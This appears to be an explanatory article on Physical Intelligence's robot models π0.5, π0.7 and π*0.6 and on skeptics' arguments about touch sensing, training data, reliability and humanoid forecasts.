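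The team tested π0.5 in three real homes outside the training data, where it put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. It succeeded fairly consistently, but it had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

A separate experiment in mock homes tested memorization more directly. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of different training samples the same. Performance generally improved as the number of locations grew. The 104-location model had not seen the test homes, but it did about as well on the tasks tested as a version trained on recordings from those homes.

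The web data had a narrower effect. Removing it did not significantly change overall performance in the mock homes, but made the robot much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. RT-2's central idea still helped, mostly with recognizing what the instruction referred to.

The evidence for generalization to new scenes and objects is fairly strong, though it comes from the company's own tests. But the tasks in those tests, putting away dishes and laundry, closely resembled the housework in the training recordings.

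### π0.7: quality labels and pictures of the goal

π0.7, announced in April 2026, extends the claim to new embodiments and new tasks. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained the model on a much more uneven mixture of data, including failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. A policy that copies all of this indiscriminately will copy the mistakes too, but filtering out the poor recordings would throw away useful information.

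The team instead labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake in the current segment. During training, the model learns which movements go with which labels. At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a higher speed than in most of the recordings.

To check whether the labels helped, Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model for laundry folding. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human demonstrations, or all of them, with and without labels. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving.

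The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter image model generates them from the current view and the next step of the task. A subgoal image can show details that an instruction to open a fridge leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. The policy then only has to produce the movements that lead from the current view to the subgoal image.

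π0.7 followed instructions better than its predecessors. It did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 in a test where the robot had to put rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin, after training data that always showed the reverse. This is close to asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot has always picked up the soup. In a second test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only the opposite, and it needed the subgoal images to succeed. Much like the critics, Ai and colleagues say that a model trained on scenes with only one behaviour will often ignore its instructions.

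The main test of a new embodiment was folding T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are large industrial machines. The company had recorded shirt folding on a smaller, lighter robot but never on this one. For comparison, ten of its most experienced teleoperators each tried the same task three times on the UR5e without practice. They averaged 375 hours of experience, but none had folded shirts with these arms.

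| | Success rate | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Expert teleoperators, first attempts | 80.6% | 90.9% |

π0.7 did more than replay the old movements. People using the smaller robot tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 approached it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

The model's match with the experts is less certain than it looks. With only 30 attempts, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way. There is also probably a small error in the count or the percentage, since 30 attempts cannot give a rate of exactly 80.6%. The experts would presumably have improved with practice too. And the model had already learned other tasks from recordings on the UR5e, so the result shows it transferring a skill between two familiar robots. That is still a considerable advance on the simple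 object-moving skills that Google's RT-2-X learned from other robots in 2023.

π0.7's results on new tasks depended on how long the tasks were. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones without any demonstrations collected for those tasks. When given a single instruction for a longer task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed only part of it, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

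π0.7 did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the sweet potato. The team used several of these coached attempts to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot then performed about as well without the person. This avoids recording new movements by teleoperation, which is slow. But the robot was following a procedure that people had planned, not one it had worked out for itself.

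Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. These robots are generalizing, but failing at new tasks 20% to 40% of the time makes them far from dependable.

### What counts as unseen?

Those figures depend on knowing which tasks are unseen. Ai and colleagues admit that they often can't tell, because the dataset is so large. They know which tasks they did not deliberately record, but a related movement may appear under a different label or in the middle of another task.

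Nobody collected demonstrations of the air fryer task, for example, but the training data did contain something like it. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with related material in the DROID dataset. Neither of its own recordings showed a robot loading food, and both looked quite different from the test.

Ai and colleagues reply that by generalization they mean recombining familiar pieces. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a robot to cook a sweet potato, because the robot is useful whether its movements are new or come from its training data. But the difference matters to a researcher trying to predict what the robot will manage next. If success depends on a close match in the data, the 60% to 80% range will not hold for tasks without one.

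The team's data-diversity experiment doesn't settle the question. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first was clearly worse at short unseen tasks, so variety matters as well as quantity. But the most varied recordings are the most likely to contain a close match for an unusual task, so removing them would hurt a model whether it recombines skills or relies on near-copies.

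This problem affects the shirt-folding result less, because it is easier to check which robot made a recording than to find every movement that resembles loading an air fryer. Researchers could test new tasks more strictly by removing all related recordings and retraining the model, as O'Neill and colleagues did when they left the Bridge dataset out of RT-2-X's training data.

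## What do skeptics say is missing, and how have they been answered?

Hausman argues that robots lack intelligence more than they lack good hardware. Sequoia Capital summed up part of his podcast interview as "Deployment reveals the true intelligence bottleneck". The simplest evidence for this view is teleoperation. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus served drinks at a party in October 2024, apparently with people steering it remotely. Understanding AI (2026) points out that the robot was physically able to do a bartender's work but lacked the software to do it on its own.

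Hardware still limits what robots can do. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, works for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs about 10 minutes to cool down. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began falling over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg flexed and eventually let a cable come loose. These problems matter less for arms on fixed or wheeled bases, which Physical Intelligence mostly uses, so Hausman's claim is easier to defend for those robots. Many skeptics agree that software is the harder problem but doubt that cameras, recorded demonstrations and a model borrowed from language research can solve it.

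### Can cameras replace touch?

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots will not learn to use their hands well from video alone. Brooks helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

His argument starts with the history of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to output. Brooks says its three great successes all relied on engineers who prepared the input:

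- For speech recognition, they cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split those into frequency bands. The methods came from telephone engineering.
- For image recognition, they used networks that keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys inspired this design.
- For language models, they divided the text into tokens.

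Touch has no equivalent, because people have never developed a technology for recording it, storing it and playing it back.

Brooks then describes how much people depend on touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles and takes four times as long. A reader replied that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires.

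The historical part of Brooks's argument is weaker than the rest. Engineers did prepare the inputs, but they now do less of that work for images. The VLMs inside current robot models cut each picture into a grid of patches and learn most of the remaining processing, without the specialized pattern-matching layers that Brooks describes. Touch might also need less hand-designed processing than he expects, although someone would still have to record the data.

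Brooks mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people at work. Such videos show where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. VLA models such as π0 learn mostly from teleoperated robots, so their training data includes the commands that made a real gripper do the job. This avoids translating human hand movements into robot ones, but it doesn't supply the missing sense of touch. Brooks notes that teleoperators get very crude force feedback at best. When a reader suggested other sensors, he replied that his claim was about learning from ordinary cameras alone.

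### Holson's household Olympics

Benjie Holson, then a colleague of Brooks, turned the same doubts into a practical test, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. It set 15 household tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. He chose the tasks to expose four weaknesses of robots trained on demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite all four, but using a key or spreading peanut butter seemed to require a more capable one.

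Holson expected most of the tasks to take from a month to a year and a half, though he thought hanging up a dress shirt might take 3 to 10 years. About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots doing most of the tasks on his list. Press reports put the total at 10 or 11, probably because they differ on whether to count an orange that the robot peeled with a tool. Holson's rules did not allow the tool, and the company didn't count the task as a success.

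The team fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. The model for turning a sock inside out, for example, learned from 176 successful demonstrations. The robots averaged a 52% success rate and 72% task progress. Understanding AI reports that they took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

For comparison, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard VLM without π0.6's training on robot data. It never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so knowledge from the internet was not enough by itself.

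In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson conceded that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do, and that he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing. A wrist camera seems to substitute for it. The camera shows the rubber fingertips deforming when the gripper closes on something, and the bread giving way when the knife presses down. The model can learn from such images how hard to push.

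These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. He had told a reader that speed was not the issue, and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." That looks wrong for using a key or spreading peanut butter, at least for robots trained by teleoperation. But the match experiment would also lead one to expect slow, unreliable success, since the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match. Holson's tasks also did not include Brooks's example of feeling for an object in the inside pocket of a bag, where a camera cannot see.

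The Olympics also provide some evidence against Hausman's view of hardware. Physical Intelligence failed to win two of the five gold medals and blamed the gripper both times. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

Holson still doubts that the robots are reliable and safe enough. He told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data. But he cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. In January 2026 he set harder tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

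### Small mistakes and learning from practice

Few customers would accept a robot that fails half the time. Reliability is especially hard to achieve with imitation learning because errors compound. A robot trained only on demonstrations without mistakes learns little about recovering from them, so one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where another is more likely.

Suppose a robot chooses a new action chunk twice a second, as π0 does, and makes a serious mistake in one chunk out of 1,000 (an invented rate). A five-minute task takes 600 chunks, so the chance of at least one such mistake is

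1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

A robot that can recover from a bad choice loses a few seconds, but one that can't fails almost half its attempts even though 99.9% of its choices are good.

Physical Intelligence answered with π∗0.6, a November 2025 model that learns from practice. According to Understanding AI, robots attempted difficult tasks such as making coffee and folding laundry, sometimes alone and sometimes with people who stepped in when something went wrong. These corrections are useful because they start from mistakes the robot actually makes.

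The robot's own attempts are harder to learn from, since nobody marks which movements helped. In its paper on π∗0.6, the company uses a value function, a second network that estimates how many more steps the task will take, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it estimates 100 steps. If the estimate is 60 after the robot has taken 20 of them, those movements saved 20 steps. If it has risen to 110, they added 30. The team labels movements as good or bad accordingly, counts human corrections as good, and trains the policy on all of them. At run time, the team asks the policy for good movements. π0.7's quality labels use a similar idea.

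The paper reports that on some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. It also reports that a robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These are large improvements, but halving the failure rate could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal in a factory. The robots learned to recover from some mistakes. In a trial at a chocolate factory, one picked up two boxes by accident, pulled them apart and put one back.

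Deployment by customers is a tougher test. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced on 13 October that outside companies could upload their own recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them over the internet. In Utah, a company called Actor uses a model to drive a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck during commercial work. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, spent four days collecting data and retraining a model until its two-armed robot could smooth the rough edges of parts for building more such robots.

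These examples show that the models can be adapted to very different machines, and that other companies can do at least some of the adapting themselves. They provide much less evidence of reliability. The announcement doesn't include success rates, speeds compared with human workers, or counts of how often people had to intervene. Actor's loader has no operator inside, but someone may supervise it remotely. Physical Intelligence also acknowledges that some partners had trouble with their network connections, which is a serious weakness for a robot that depends on a distant data centre.

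### Is the language-model recipe wrong for robots?

Some critics think better sensors and more practice will not be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes their case, drawing on the MIT Technology Review article *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon* (8 October 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that the approaches behind language models do not work for robotics. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says the belief that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed.

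LeCun and Hurst criticise the field for different reasons. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has long favoured models that predict the results of actions in an abstract form. Hurst stresses how hard it is to make a robot move like a person, which is partly a mechanical problem. The article's claim that VLA robots are highly likely to fail outside their training data is too strong if π0.7's results on unseen tasks hold up.

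In The Robot Report, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantifies the data objection as a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and chatbots. The figure is how long a person would need to read the text used to train a language model. π0's 10,000 hours of demonstrations amount to a little over a year, and the human video used for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 to about 46 years. The gap is huge, but an hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs. In August 2026, the startups Generalist and Skild AI announced models that could complete a new task after a single demonstration. If that works widely, robots may need far less data than Goldberg's comparison suggests.

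Brooks also objects that robot policies usually turn current sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Early π models worked this way. Newer ones combine recent camera images, so an object stays in the model's input when an arm blocks the view, and they keep a written summary of what the robot has done. As Understanding AI explains, a robot mixing ingredients can then tell that it has already added the salt, which a picture of the bowl might not show. The memory covers up to about 15 minutes, which is too short for a job like rebuilding an engine.

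NVIDIA's Jim Fan wants to replace VLA models altogether. In an April 2026 talk, he showed a meme about their death and named world action models as their successors. One of these, DreamZero, came out in February. NVIDIA trained it on several hundred hours of video from teleoperated robots and the commands that moved them. Because DreamZero predicts video frames as well as actions, it has to learn something about how objects move when a robot touches them. Text and still photographs, which supply most of a VLM's knowledge, contain much less of that information.

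Sergey Levine replied that the two approaches differ less than Fan suggests. In his account, language models and video models both predict what comes next, but at different levels of abstraction, and a capable robot will need many such levels. People's plans also become more abstract the further ahead they think. Someone in San Francisco planning a trip to New York may imagine picking up the car keys, but not the exact seat on the plane.

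π0.7 fits this view, since it plans in words and also generates subgoal images. But Levine's reply doesn't settle which kind of prediction should come first in training, or which makes better use of a given amount of data. On that question Fan has some evidence, because adding human video clearly improved GR00T 2. Fan also argues that head-mounted cameras could do for robots what customers' cars do for Tesla, by supplying a constant stream of data. Understanding AI objects that Waymo leads Tesla in robotaxis without such a stream, and credits years of trial and error on real roads. This suggests that a world action model would still need the kind of practice that π∗0.6 gets.

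### Forecasts, funding and what robots could do

A humanoid is a kind of body, while a VLA model is software that can control many kinds of body. When a forecast about humanoids fails, the cause may be cost, overheating or falls, so it is weak evidence against VLA models. The boldest forecasts have been about humanoids:

| Forecast | What robots were doing |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, summer 2025: Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue | In January 2026 Musk said that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories |
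| Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, January 2026: humanoids will match human ability within the year | In October 2026 Agility's deployed robots were still limited to simple jobs such as moving bins |
| Morgan Stanley: nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 in 2025 |
| 1X: humanoids in homes by the end of 2026 | In October 2026 its Neo robot still needed a remote operator for most tasks |

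Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* reports that fewer than 10% of the humanoids shipped the previous year went into real-world use, and that universities bought most of them for research.

Hausman's own claims are harder to check. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, he said that if Physical Intelligence succeeds, "it's going to be the most valuable business of all time". The prediction is conditional and has no date, so no result could disprove it soon. Three months earlier, his company's robots had averaged 52% on Holson's tasks. He has also said that people, himself included, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics".

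Investors put large sums into Physical Intelligence well before its models were reliable. The company raised $400 million in November 2024, just after releasing π0, which could fold laundry but sometimes failed. It raised another $600 million a year later, around the time of π∗0.6, at a reported valuation of $5.6 billion. Investors were funding what they hoped the research would lead to, so these sums are not evidence of what the robots could do.

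Demonstration videos can mislead because a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Physical Intelligence partly avoided this problem in its Robot Olympics by publishing average success rates alongside its videos.

Among the skeptics, Holson made forecasts that were far too pessimistic for most of his own tasks. Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and Hurst expects useful work in homes to take about ten years. It is too early to judge either prediction.

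Self-driving cars offer a precedent for impressive demonstrations followed by slow deployment. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. The next year Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade later, Waymo carries passengers in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Holson draws the same comparison, noting that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.
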